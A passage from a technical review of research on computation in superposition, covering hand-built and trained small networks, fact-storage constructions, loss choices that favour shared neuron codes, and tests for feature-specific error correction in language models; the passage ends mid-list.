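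In the comments on the post, a reader also objected to how the task defines capacity. The rules allow each circuit its own input encoding, so the input could include a description of the circuit's weights. A general-purpose network could then compute any circuit from its description, and the number of circuits would no longer depend on the network's size. The reader suggested allowing only a binary label of about log₂T digits for each circuit. Gibson agreed that this was a good argument against the setup, and said that considering only circuits that are very deep relative to the network's width would partly avoid the problem.

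### Independent and interacting circuits

Hänni and colleagues' theorem allows computations to interact freely, since each gate can use any two outputs of the previous layer. It also doesn't require features to be statistically independent. The randomness is in the network's weights, so the theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the input, as long as the choice doesn't depend on those weights. The main restriction is that only a few values in each layer can be 1.

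Linsefors and Bushnaq's estimate requires more independence, because it assumes that noise from different circuits has random signs and mostly cancels, so it grows only in proportion to √T. If many circuits have similar weights, their errors can point in the same direction and grow in proportion to T. The rotation circuits used to test the theory had this problem because they all contained the same weights for switching the rotation on and off. *Rotations in superposition* therefore treats the average of the circuits' weights separately and adds small negative weights that make the interference from this average cancel on average.

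Bushnaq and Mendel suggested that small networks could also be chained, with later ones using the outputs of earlier ones, so that the framework would cover circuits of any kind. The repaired error calculation doesn't include this case. Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that their capacity formula may not apply directly to interacting circuits, because the connections between them also use parameters.

Their calculation also assumes that the same circuits stay active in every layer. In the discussion of *Rotations in superposition*, one of its authors described this assumption as a convenience and expected that in real networks, the results of earlier layers determine which circuits later layers use. If so, an error in an early layer could activate the wrong circuit, and the formulas above don't account for that.

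## Do hand-built networks behave as the theory predicts?

The error formulas for stacked circuits match measurements while the errors are small, but in the networks built so far, the errors stay small only when there is almost no superposition. The main evidence comes from *Rotations in superposition*, for which Linsefors and Bushnaq wrote the weights of their repaired construction in code and measured the errors at each layer.

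### A test with rotating vectors

Each small circuit in the test holds a two-dimensional vector of length 1 and rotates it once per layer by an angle chosen randomly for that circuit. The on-indicator α is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. Each circuit has four neurons, two for the vector and two for the on-indicator.

The vector neurons compute ReLU(r + 2α − 1), where r is one coordinate of the rotated vector and lies between −1 and 1. If α is 1, the input r + 1 is never negative, so subtracting α from the output gives exactly r. If α is 0, the circuit is inactive and the input r − 1 is never positive, so the neuron outputs 0 even when the vector contains small errors.

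Every layer applies the step function ReLU(2α − ½) − ReLU(2α − 3/2) to the on-indicator. This turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1, but only reduces a false reading of 0.3 to 0.1.

Linsefors and Bushnaq embedded 557 of these circuits in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and six layers, counting the input layer. They copied each circuit neuron onto six of the large network's neurons, so each of those neurons serves about 13 circuits. The circuits would need 2,228 neurons per layer if they didn't share neurons.

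The assumption that different circuits have uncorrelated weights failed badly here. The weights that all the circuits share, which handle the on-indicator, supply eight ninths of the squared signal entering an active circuit's vector neurons, and the rotation supplies the other ninth. Linsefors and Bushnaq added negative weights to cancel the average interference from this shared part, and they also had to add biases, which the original version lacked. The new method requires all circuits to have the same biases in a given layer.

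### Predicted and measured errors

The researchers ran the network with each of the 557 circuits active alone, then with 55,700 random pairs and as many random triples. A squared error of 1 is no better than always guessing zero, the average vector. The second column below comes from putting the network's dimensions into their error formula.

| Active circuits | Predicted average squared error after rotations 1 to 5 | Average circuit beats guessing until | Every circuit beats guessing until |
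|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | Rotation 4 | Rotation 2 |
| 2 | 0.03, 0.14, 0.25, 0.36, 0.47 | Rotation 3 | Rotation 1 |
| 3 | 0.07, 0.28, 0.49, 0.70, 0.91 | Rotation 3 | Never |

According to the formula, the average circuit should beat guessing after all five rotations, even with three circuits active. The formula was accurate for the first rotation with one active circuit, but the measured errors then grew by more at each layer instead of by a constant amount. By the fifth rotation, the average squared error with one active circuit was at least 1, more than 30 times the prediction.

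The formula fails because it assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. If one active circuit shares a neuron with an inactive circuit, the inactive circuit's on-indicator rises to 1/6, which the step function would remove. If two active circuits each share a neuron with the same inactive circuit, its on-indicator rises to 1/3, and part of that passes through the step function. With two circuits active, this should happen in about ten of the 555 inactive circuits.

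Even with one active circuit, false readings can add up. A neuron sums the signals of all the circuits that use it, so several readings of 1/6 can together switch it on and start the runaway growth of noise. The negative weights cancel only the average of this sum. The failures seem to start in the on-indicators of inactive circuits, which fits the claim in *Circuits in Superposition 2* that leakage from active into inactive circuits is the main source of error.

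Linsefors and Bushnaq guessed one term of the formula instead of deriving it. In a separate check, this term was off by up to 50% when errors were large, which is far too little to explain the discrepancy. They also tried a design tailored to rotations, which had smaller average errors but similar overall results.

Gibson's error-free construction for one active circuit avoids the problem. In *Ping pong computation in superposition*, Gibson reports testing an early version with randomly chosen circuits and a single layer. One layer is enough to check the method because the layer's output has the same format as its input.

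### How much sharing the usable range allows

In the discussion of the results, one of the authors said that the framework works when T(d/n)² is below about 0.004. With d = 4 and n = 1,000, this allows about 250 circuits. If each circuit had its own 4 neurons, 250 circuits would use all 1,000, so the usable range ends just where sharing would begin. The main test had 557 circuits, which puts T(d/n)² at about 0.009, more than twice the limit. The theoretical growth rate n²/d², with its constant set to 1, would give 62,500 circuits.

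The rule allows more circuits per neuron in wider networks. The circuits' total width, Td, can be at most 0.004 × n/d times the width of the large network. At n = 10,000 with the same small circuits, that factor is 10, so 25,000 circuits could share neurons that would fit only 2,500 if each circuit had its own.

This is an extrapolation from much smaller networks, and it leaves out a logarithm. The full condition is that T log(T)(d/n)² must be small. If we hold this quantity at its value for 250 circuits in 1,000 neurons, a width of 10,000 allows about 14,000 circuits, or nearly sixfold sharing. But a wider network also has room for more copies of each circuit neuron, which would make the worst errors smaller. A direct test would need 100 million weights per layer, which was too much for the laptop used in the experiments, but a single modern graphics processor could handle it.

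### Memorising random pairs

It is unclear how language models can memorise so many facts if independent circuits need so many resources. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest that looking up a fact may take only a few steps, which gives errors little time to accumulate. Facts with the same answer could also share neurons. For example, the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France both have the answer "Paris", so a model doesn't need separate neurons to look them up.

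A public challenge was set in July 2026 to study this. A network receives two symbols and must return a label. The pairs and their labels are random, so the network can only memorise them. Entrants must write a rule that produces the network's weights without training, and the resulting network must store as many facts as a trained one.

The network for the challenge has one layer of ReLU neurons, with fewer neurons than input symbols. Each symbol has two weights to each neuron, one for the first position and one for the second. A neuron's input is the sum of the first symbol's first-position weight and the second symbol's second-position weight. Output weights then give each label a score, and the network picks the label with the highest score. The researchers chose this design after switching parts of a small transformer on and off. Adding the layer of neurons increased the number of facts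 by 60% to 373%, while learned attention did no better than adding the two symbols' weights, and usually did worse.

In trained networks, the number of facts stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Networks built by the researchers' rule scaled almost as well when 90% of the answers had to be correct, but they stored about 9.7 times fewer facts. When every answer had to be correct, they stored up to about 27 times fewer, and the gap was still widening as the networks grew. Hybrid networks with hand-written input weights and trained output weights stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than fully trained networks at either level of accuracy.

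### Storing facts in silent neurons

The hand-written rule gives each label its own set of neurons, and these sets overlap. It switches off every neuron of the correct label and tries to leave as many others on as possible. Each label's score is minus the sum of its own neurons' activations, so the correct label scores 0, and a wrong label scores less than 0 if at least one of its neurons is on. The rule marks the correct label with inactive neurons because inactive ReLU neurons all output exactly 0. Active neurons can have different values, so if the rule switched on the correct label's neurons instead, a wrong label with a few strongly active neurons could get a higher score.

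The input weights are −1, 0 or +1. For each neuron, the rule lists all the facts whose label uses it:

- It gives −1 to the first symbols that appear most often in the list, and does the same for the second symbols.
- If a fact in the list has no symbol with −1, both of its symbols get 0.
- All remaining symbols get +1.

Suppose the list contains the pairs A1–B1, A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3. A1 and B1 appear most often, so they get −1. A3 and B3 get 0, and the rest get +1. The table shows the neuron's input for every possible pair.

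| | B1 (−1) | B2 (+1) | B3 (0) | B4 (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (−1) | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A2 (+1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A3 (0) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A4 (+1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron is off for all four listed pairs, as required. It is also off for four of the other twelve, such as A4–B1. If a wrong label has five neurons, each independently off with probability one third, all five are off about 0.4% of the time. The label then ties with the correct one. Ten neurons per label would reduce this to about 0.002%, but each neuron would then serve twice as many labels and have to be off for twice as many facts, so fewer pairs would switch it on. The researchers therefore searched for the best number of neurons per label at each network size.

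Trained networks seem to do the opposite and store facts as patterns of active neurons. Their input weights are also more spread out. When a network is trained on only as many facts as the hand-written rule can store, its input weights form three clusters, one around zero and one on either side. Near full capacity, the clusters mostly blur together.

High capacity alone does not show that a rule works like a trained network. Linsefors and Bushnaq can store every possible pair perfectly using one more neuron than there are input symbols. The extra neuron is always on and supplies a constant. The first symbol switches off all the other neurons except its own, and the second sets that neuron's activation y to the number of the correct label. Label number c gets the score 2cy − c², which is highest when c = y. Only two neurons are active for any fact, and the researchers doubt that training would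 produce anything similar.

### How much of the gap comes from each set of weights

Training the output weights raised the capacity of the hand-written rule about 2.8-fold (9.7/3.5 ≈ 2.8). The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from the input weights. The hand-written input weights are still much better than random ones, which stored far fewer facts even with trained output weights.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports a similar comparison for another construction. Training its input half increased capacity about threefold, training its output half about fourfold, and training both about eightfold. When Linsefors and Bushnaq adapted this construction to their task, it outperformed their hybrid in preliminary tests but did much worse than a fully trained network. The gap can be smaller on other tasks. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025),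 trained networks memorised about 2 bits of a random table per parameter, compared with 1.58 for the best hand-built solution.

A network can closely match a formula for its error without having high capacity. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built layers that store F facts, each linking an input vector to an output vector. Each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input. The output weights add up one contribution per fact, so a query returns a mixture of all the stored outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. The correct output has a weight of about 1, and the others cause interference.

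For F facts, randomly spread vectors with r coordinates and a layer of n neurons, the correct answer outscores every wrong one by at least about 1 − C√(F ln F/(nr)), where C is a constant. When Garcia and colleagues varied the number of facts and neurons, the smallest measured lead followed this formula closely, with an R² of at least 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The formula also implies that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights, up to a logarithmic factor. But their best version, which fits the weights to the data by least squares instead of choosing them at random, needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer.

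The gap narrowed to at most threefold when the layers were placed inside a transformer block. Attention supplies the block's layer with only an approximation of the stored input, so a tiny lead is no longer enough. In a related test with trained layers, the block's accuracy lagged until the lead was well above zero, even though the layer on its own gave the right answer for every fact.

A network can store more facts than it learns in training, because training doesn't always find the best weights. One variant of the small transformer in the challenge learned at most 504 facts. When a reader copied in the weights of a similar network that had learned 672, the variant answered all 672 correctly. AI agents have since written rules for setting the weights that store about as many facts as the trained networks do, so the 9.7-fold gap was due to the researchers' first rule, not a limit on hand-written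 weights.

### Recognising famous names

Another experiment from 2026 is small enough to compare a hand-built network with a trained one neuron by neuron. The network takes a first name and a last name from a list of eight famous athletes and must classify whether they belong to the same person.

The hand-built version has six neurons. We can number the athletes from 0 to 7 in binary, using three digits. Each digit has two neurons, one for the four athletes with a 0 in that position and one for the four with a 1. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on the first and last names of its four athletes and a bias of −1, as in the universal AND construction. It switches on only if both names come from its group, so the number of active neurons equals the number of digits on which the two names agree. Subtracting 2.5 from this number gives a positive score only if all three digits agree.

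| Name | Active neurons | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 3 | 0.5 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 | −0.5 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | 0 | −2.5 | Not famous |

Doubling the number of athletes adds only two neurons, so 64 athletes need 12.

The researchers then trained a network with six neurons on the same task. It matched their design only in part. A couple of neurons detected groups of famous names as expected, but others worked in pairs and used subtraction. Each first name has a number, and the matching last name has the opposite number, such as +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, or +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. The two neurons in a pair compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two numbers. For a famous name, s is 0 and both neurons are off. For Peyton Ruth, s is 1, so one neuron switches on, and its output counts against the name being famous.

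Two such neurons can recognise any number of famous names, provided no first or last name appears twice. The pair checks only whether a single sum is zero, so this isn't computation in superposition. The method also needs more precision as the number of names grows. With a million athletes and whole-number values, some values must be at least 500,000 in size, while the neurons must still detect a difference of 1. With the original eight athletes, two-neuron networks reliably learned the method from suitable starting weights. Random changes of about 10% to all the weights lowered their accuracy, but further training restored it.

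Subtraction suits this task because the task requires only one yes/no answer. A later layer that looks up facts about the athlete would also need the athlete's identity. The three active neurons in the hand-built network encode the athlete's number in binary, whereas the two-neuron network outputs two zeros for every famous name. The researchers expect larger networks to use the group-based method where identity matters, but they haven't tested this.

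## Do small trained networks learn to compute this way?

Small networks can learn to compute more functions than they have neurons, but whether they do depends on how training penalises errors. Researchers established this only in 2026, after an earlier example turned out to have another explanation.

### An early example

The first trained network of this kind was the absolute-value model of Elhage and colleagues, which had 40 neurons for 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When features were often active, the network used its neurons for only the most important ones. When features were rare, each neuron helped compute the absolute values of several features.

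However, the network also applied a ReLU to each of its 100 outputs, so it had a nonlinear step for every feature. It used these ReLUs to remove interference. When two features shared a neuron, most of the interference often went from one to the other. Another neuron then pushed the disturbed output below zero, and that output's ReLU set it to 0.

### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a network without output ReLUs to test parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a trained network's weights into parts that each do one job. Their own method looks for parts that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. To check such a method, they needed networks whose correct parts they already knew.

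The network had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 input features. Each feature was usually 0 and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and the network had to return x + ReLU(x) for each feature x. A fixed random matrix mapped the features to nearly perpendicular directions in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, mapped the stream to the outputs. The stream carried x to the output, so the neurons seemed to need only to supply the 100 ReLU terms.

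One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly. The naive solution is to do this for 50 features and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature produces a squared error of ReLU(x)², which averages 1/6 when x is between −1 and 1. Half the features have no error, so the average across all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and spread each feature over several neurons, so it looked like an example of computation in superposition. The decomposition method found a separate part for each of the 100 functions.

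### An unintended mixing term

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026; first posted in June 2025) attributes the lower error to a flaw in the set-up. The 100 random directions overlap slightly, by about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, so when one feature is active, the residual stream also changes the other 99 outputs a little. The neurons have to cancel these changes, so their real target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

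This mixing can make the task easier to do with few neurons. Suppose there are two features and one neuron, and M adds 0.3 times each feature to the other's target. The neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and sends 0.65 times the result to both outputs.

| Input | Targets | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1, 0.3 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.245 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.3, 1 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.245 |
| x₁ = −1 | 0, −0.3 | 0, 0 | 0.09 |
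| x₂ = −1 | −0.3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.67. Without mixing, the total is at least 1 for any single neuron and exactly 1 for the naive solution. The shared neuron can't distinguish the two features, but mixing makes their targets more alike.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on the target ReLU(x) + Mx and reproduced the original results. Using a random matrix for M worked about as well as using the real overlaps. The error fell as the entries of M grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. When M was zero, the network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs.

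M might still have only guided training towards a shared solution that works without it. To test this, the researchers took a network trained with mixing and kept training it without mixing. Its error immediately returned to the naive level.

They also tried to write the network's weights by hand, using only M. These weights gave an error below the naive error over a range of mixing strengths but didn't match the trained network, so they explained where the advantage comes from without fully explaining the mechanism. The finding also meant that the decomposition method had not yet been tested on a real case of computation in superposition. Heimersheim, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the original paper.

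### Why the loss matters

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual stream, which sets M to zero. Following a suggestion by Bushnaq, they also trained the network to minimise the fourth power of each error instead of its square. The fourth power penalises large errors much more heavily, so training should be less likely to produce a network that ignores half of its features.

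There are 100 inputs with a single active feature of value 1. Their outputs form a 100 × 100 matrix, which should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With 50 neurons, the matrix has a rank of at most 50, so by the Eckart–Young theorem its total squared error is at least 50, or 0.5 per feature. The naive solution already reaches this minimum, so under squared error a shared solution can at best tie with it.

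Now suppose a shared solution returns every feature at strength g, where 1 is the correct value. Borobia and colleagues' lower limit on interference implies that the typical error in each of the 99 other outputs is at least g/√99, or about 0.1g. The table assumes the interference is at this minimum and evenly spread.

| Solution | Error in the active feature | Error in each other output | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
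|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (average over features) | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared, g = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Shared, g = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.0057 |
| Shared, g = 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.010 |

When errors are raised to the fourth power, many small errors add far less to the loss than a few large ones, so sharing gives a much lower loss. The best strength in this calculation is 0.82, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured an average of 0.81 in their trained network. The close agreement is partly luck, because real interference is uneven and their inputs had two active features on average. But the calculation does explain why the network returns values that are too small, since weakening every output by a fifth also weakens the interference by a fifth.

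The same argument shows that sharing has the lower loss for any exponent above 2. At exactly 2, the two solutions tie. This agrees with the experiments, in which exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all led to sharing. Those networks handled all 100 features about equally well, and the standard deviation of the error across features was 3% to 5% of the mean error. With an exponent of 2, the network learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest.

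### Inside the trained network

The input weights of the network trained on the fourth power fall into two distinct groups. Each feature connects to between five and seven neurons with large positive weights of about 0.34, and to all the others with small negative weights of about −0.02. The neurons with large weights form the feature's codeword. A positive value of the feature switches on these neurons, while the rest stay off. The output weights then recover the value from mostly the same neurons. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features.

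Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether a feature is identified by which neurons are active rather than by their exact activations. They recorded the activations one feature produced in its codeword, then placed these values on another feature's codeword of the same length. The second feature's output was the largest in every case.

They next replaced all the network's weights with a simple rule. Given the codewords, the rule needs only three numbers: the input weight inside a codeword, the input weight outside it, and an overall scale for the output weights. The rule computes the output weights from the input weights using the pseudoinverse, a standard formula that approximately undoes the input step. The table compares the resulting loss with that of other networks.

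| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords with equal loads and small overlaps, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codewords with reduced overlaps, three numbers | 1.36 |
| Random codewords, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Naive solution with a constant added to the ignored outputs | 26 |
| Naive solution | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

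These ratios exaggerate the differences in accuracy because they compare fourth powers of the errors. A loss 28 times as high corresponds to errors about 2.3 times as large, and a ratio of 1.13 corresponds to errors 3% larger.

The codewords that training found don't seem to be special, since designed ones work equally well. It matters more that codewords overlap little and that all neurons carry similar loads. The remaining gap comes from small variations in the weights, which the researchers only partly explain. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller input weights, and this accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when the researchers fitted individual weights to a designed code in which every neuron served the same number of features, the weights varied almost as much.

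The codewords resemble the random sparse code of the universal AND construction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match suggestive rather than exact, because the construction computes ANDs of yes/no features, while their network computes ReLUs of continuous features.

To check whether the random embedding from the original experiment mattered, they restored it, still without the residual connection, and the network learned practically the same solution. A network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread its errors evenly, but they didn't examine its codewords.

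### Does the advantage last in wider networks?

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks on the same kind of task and asked how many features can be active before a linear readout with a threshold can fail to detect one of them. They calculated this limit from the input weights alone, for the hardest feature to detect. The next table gives the average limits for networks with twice as many features as neurons. A limit of 4.5 means detection is always possible with four active features but not with five.

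| Neurons | Trained on squared error | Random weights | Trained on fourth power | Fourth power relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 1.36 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 10.5 | 1.18 |

The choice of loss had a large effect at every width. Networks trained on squared error did far worse than random ones because they gave some features hardly any weight. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error did better than random ones, and their limit grew predictably with width. From the three smaller widths, Borobia and colleagues forecast a limit of 10.8 for 400 neurons, and then measured 10.5.

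But the advantage over random weights shrinks as the networks get wider. If the trends continued, it would vanish at around 3,000 neurons, though Borobia and colleagues warn that four widths are too few for a forecast. All the networks also trained for the same number of steps, and the widest may have needed more. The limits describe the worst combination of active features. They also assume yes/no features, while the networks trained on continuous values.

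### A dense solution for the universal AND task

Trained networks don't always use small codewords. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task, typically with 100 features, 1,000 neurons and three features active at once. 100 features form 4,950 pairs, so the layer has to compute about five ANDs per neuron.

This experiment also needed a special loss. When three features are active, three pairs are true (both features active), 291 have one active feature, and 4,656 have none, so a network that always outputs 0 would be right almost every time. Newgas weighted the errors so that the three kinds of pair counted equally in total. An error on a true pair therefore counts about 1,550 times as much as an error on a pair with no active features.

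In the solution that training found, every neuron has a substantial weight from every feature. The weights take only two values, such as 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their weights from those two features. The table shows the activations with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the effect of other active features.

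| x₁ | x₂ | Both weights positive | Only x₁'s positive | Only x₂'s positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To read the AND, we add the averages of the two groups whose weights have the same sign, subtract the averages of the other two groups, and multiply by 4. This gives 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last. Averaging over many neurons reduces the noise from other active features, as it does in the hand-written constructions.

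Newgas concludes that this circuit doesn't correspond to the theoretical constructions. It clearly differs from the sparse construction, in which most weights are 0. But, as Newgas notes in passing, it is close to Hänni and colleagues' layer of random, normally distributed weights, which has the same kind of readout.

A dense circuit makes sense at this size. If each neuron connected to only 5% of the features, a pair of features would share 2.5 neurons on average, and about 8% of pairs would share none. In the dense circuit, all 1,000 neurons contribute to every readout. Newgas estimates that the dense circuit's squared error scales as k²/n, where k is the number of active features. A similar estimate for the sparse construction, at the connection density used in its proof, gives k/√n, ignoring logarithms. By these estimates, the dense circuit has the smaller error when few features are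 active and the layer is wide.

The networks kept this solution even when they had 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair its own. Training could easily reach a solution that spread each AND over the whole layer, so a shortage of neurons wasn't the only reason for sharing. With ten or more active features, training began to find poorer solutions, especially in narrow layers. Some networks only added the two features together, and others left their input weights at their random starting values and relied entirely on the readout.

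### A network that works like a Bloom filter

Small codewords also appeared in a network trained with a more common loss. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, gave a one-layer network the sum of several word vectors, each multiplied by a random positive number. The network had to assign equal probability to those words and almost none to the rest of a large vocabulary. The loss measured the difference between the correct probabilities and the network's, much as in language model training.

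A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. Each possible item has a few random positions in a row of switches, and adding an item to the set turns on its switches. An item counts as present if all its switches are on. Items in the set always pass this test, and another item passes by mistake only if the stored items have turned on all its switches. The chance of this mistake falls exponentially as the row gets longer. It is about 0.8% when the row has ten switches for each stored item, and about 0.007% when it has twenty.

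Gibson's network seems to use the same method. Its input weights have two clusters of values, which give each word a codeword, and the large output weights follow exactly the same pattern. The incoming sum varies between positions because the words have different multipliers and some codewords overlap. The ReLU layer flattens these differences, so each position is roughly on or off. A word then gets the highest score if its whole codeword is on.

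The network's mistakes also fit this description. On most inputs, nearly all the probability went to the correct words. On a few, another word received about the same probability as the correct ones, and in the example Gibson examined, the correct words' codewords together covered the extra word's codeword. Words with all but one position covered received much less probability. This pattern of rare but large errors differs from the usual picture of superposition, in which every reading contains a small error.

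Gibson doesn't claim a complete explanation. The positive weights vary in size, unlike in the hand-written version, and a calculation based on the codewords underestimates how well the network performs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report nearly the same unexplained details in their own network, although it must return a value for each feature, while Gibson's only has to detect which words are present.

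If a network's weights contain such codes, it should be possible to find them without running the network. Feature channel coding, a method from 2025, does this for several small trained networks. It treats the neurons that serve a feature as a channel and infers the computation from the pattern of channels in the weight matrices. It also doesn't need a second network trained to find feature directions. Such codes are easy to read when there are clear gaps between large and small weights, as in the networks above.

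### How much this supports the theory

The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim is good evidence that ordinary training can find a shared solution, because it has no mixing term or output ReLUs that could explain the result. But it computes only two functions per neuron, far short of the growth rates in the theory. Each function also depends on a single feature, so the network never has to combine features, as it would to compute an AND. Newgas's networks do combine features, but they receive each input feature separately instead of in superposition.

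The result also depends on what counts as a good solution. In the calculation for one active feature, a strength of 0.81 gives a total squared error of about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the naive solution. The shared network is therefore better only if a few large errors matter more than many small ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's comparison of errors across features leaves out the small errors that interference causes in the outputs of inactive features, because it measures each feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive.

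Whether a layer inside a larger network faces a similar trade-off depends on how later layers use its outputs. If they apply thresholds, many small errors do no harm, while a missing feature can't be recovered. If they add up many outputs, small errors can accumulate.

All these networks have a single hidden layer, so they can't show whether training keeps errors from growing from layer to layer. Repeated weakening would also be a problem. If each of five layers returned 0.81 times the correct value, a value of 1 would shrink to 0.35. Later weights could scale it up again but would amplify the interference by the same factor. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether sharing still arises in deeper networks, and whether such networks learn anything like the correction layers that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand.

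## Does the theory describe real language models?

Nobody has yet shown that a language model computes more functions than it has neurons. The best evidence that one does is indirect and concerns error correction, which a network needs if it computes with overlapping features. The evidence against it comes from researchers who counted the working parts of models or examined neurons one at a time.

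### A test for error correction

Error correction has to remove interference but keep the real features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) therefore predict that a push along one feature's direction should affect a model more than an equally large push split between two features, because the split push looks more like interference.

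They tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For 30 short pieces of web text, they took the activations from an early layer, rotated them by increasing angles towards a chosen direction, and ran the rest of the model. Then they measured how far the activations near the end had moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, as earlier studies had also found. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect passed a threshold, then did the same for mixtures of two directions.

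To compare mixtures with pure directions, they assumed that the effect depends on xᵖ + yᵖ, where x and y are the sizes of the push along the two directions, in units of the push that reaches the threshold on its own. If p is 2, only the total length of the push matters, by Pythagoras' theorem, so a mixture is as effective as a pure push of the same length. An even mixture of length s has x = y = s/√2 and reaches the threshold when 2(s/√2)ᵖ = 1, which gives s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). For p = 3, the mixture must be 12% longer than a pure push. As p grows, the extra length approaches 41%.

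If the exponent p is 2, the effect is a quadratic function of the push, and such a function has at most one independent axis per dimension. It therefore can't single out all the features in a model that stores more features than it has dimensions, so the theory predicts that p is above 2 for feature directions.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so the researchers used three kinds of candidates. The first kind, contrastive directions, are differences between the average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second kind came from a sparse autoencoder, and the third from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The controls were random directions, the main axes of variation in the activations (PCA), and average differences between randomly paired activations. The last column of the table below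 is calculated from the median p.

| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra length an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
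| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The effect is small but consistent. For contrastive directions, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layer, threshold, kind of text or measure of the effect, and when they repeated the test on five other open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. When they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

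Inaccurate candidate directions could explain why the effect is small. The researchers also tested a toy network that removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. For the true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4. For directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for language models. But the toy network has only two layers, yes/no features and an unusual nonlinear function, so the researchers don't rely much on its exact values.

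They also point out that something other than error correction may explain the insensitivity to small pushes. Training may have made the model robust, or later layers may move unusual activations back towards the region where real ones lie.

Even if the model does correct errors, its features may not share neurons. Suppose the residual stream stores 10,000 features in 3,500 dimensions, and each feature has its own neuron with a threshold. A push along one feature can pass that feature's threshold, while a push of the same length split between two features stays below both. The exponent would then be above 2 even though each neuron computes only one function. The study is therefore stronger evidence for superposition in the residual stream, with some nonlinear error correction, than for computation in superposition.

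### Many shallow circuits

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes language models much as the theory of small circuits does. In this picture, a model is a huge collection of shallow circuits that can be chained because each one's output is the type of input the others take. Reinforcement learning favours circuits that combine well.

Each pass through the model ends in a single token, a word or part of a word that carries only about ten bits. The post describes this as a serious bottleneck for longer reasoning and suggests that wildly superhuman abilities may require a different approach. The post also includes a guess that ordinary safety training aligns most of the circuits individually.

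Many of the commenters accepted the description but not the conclusions, which the author agreed were much more speculative. They raised several objections:

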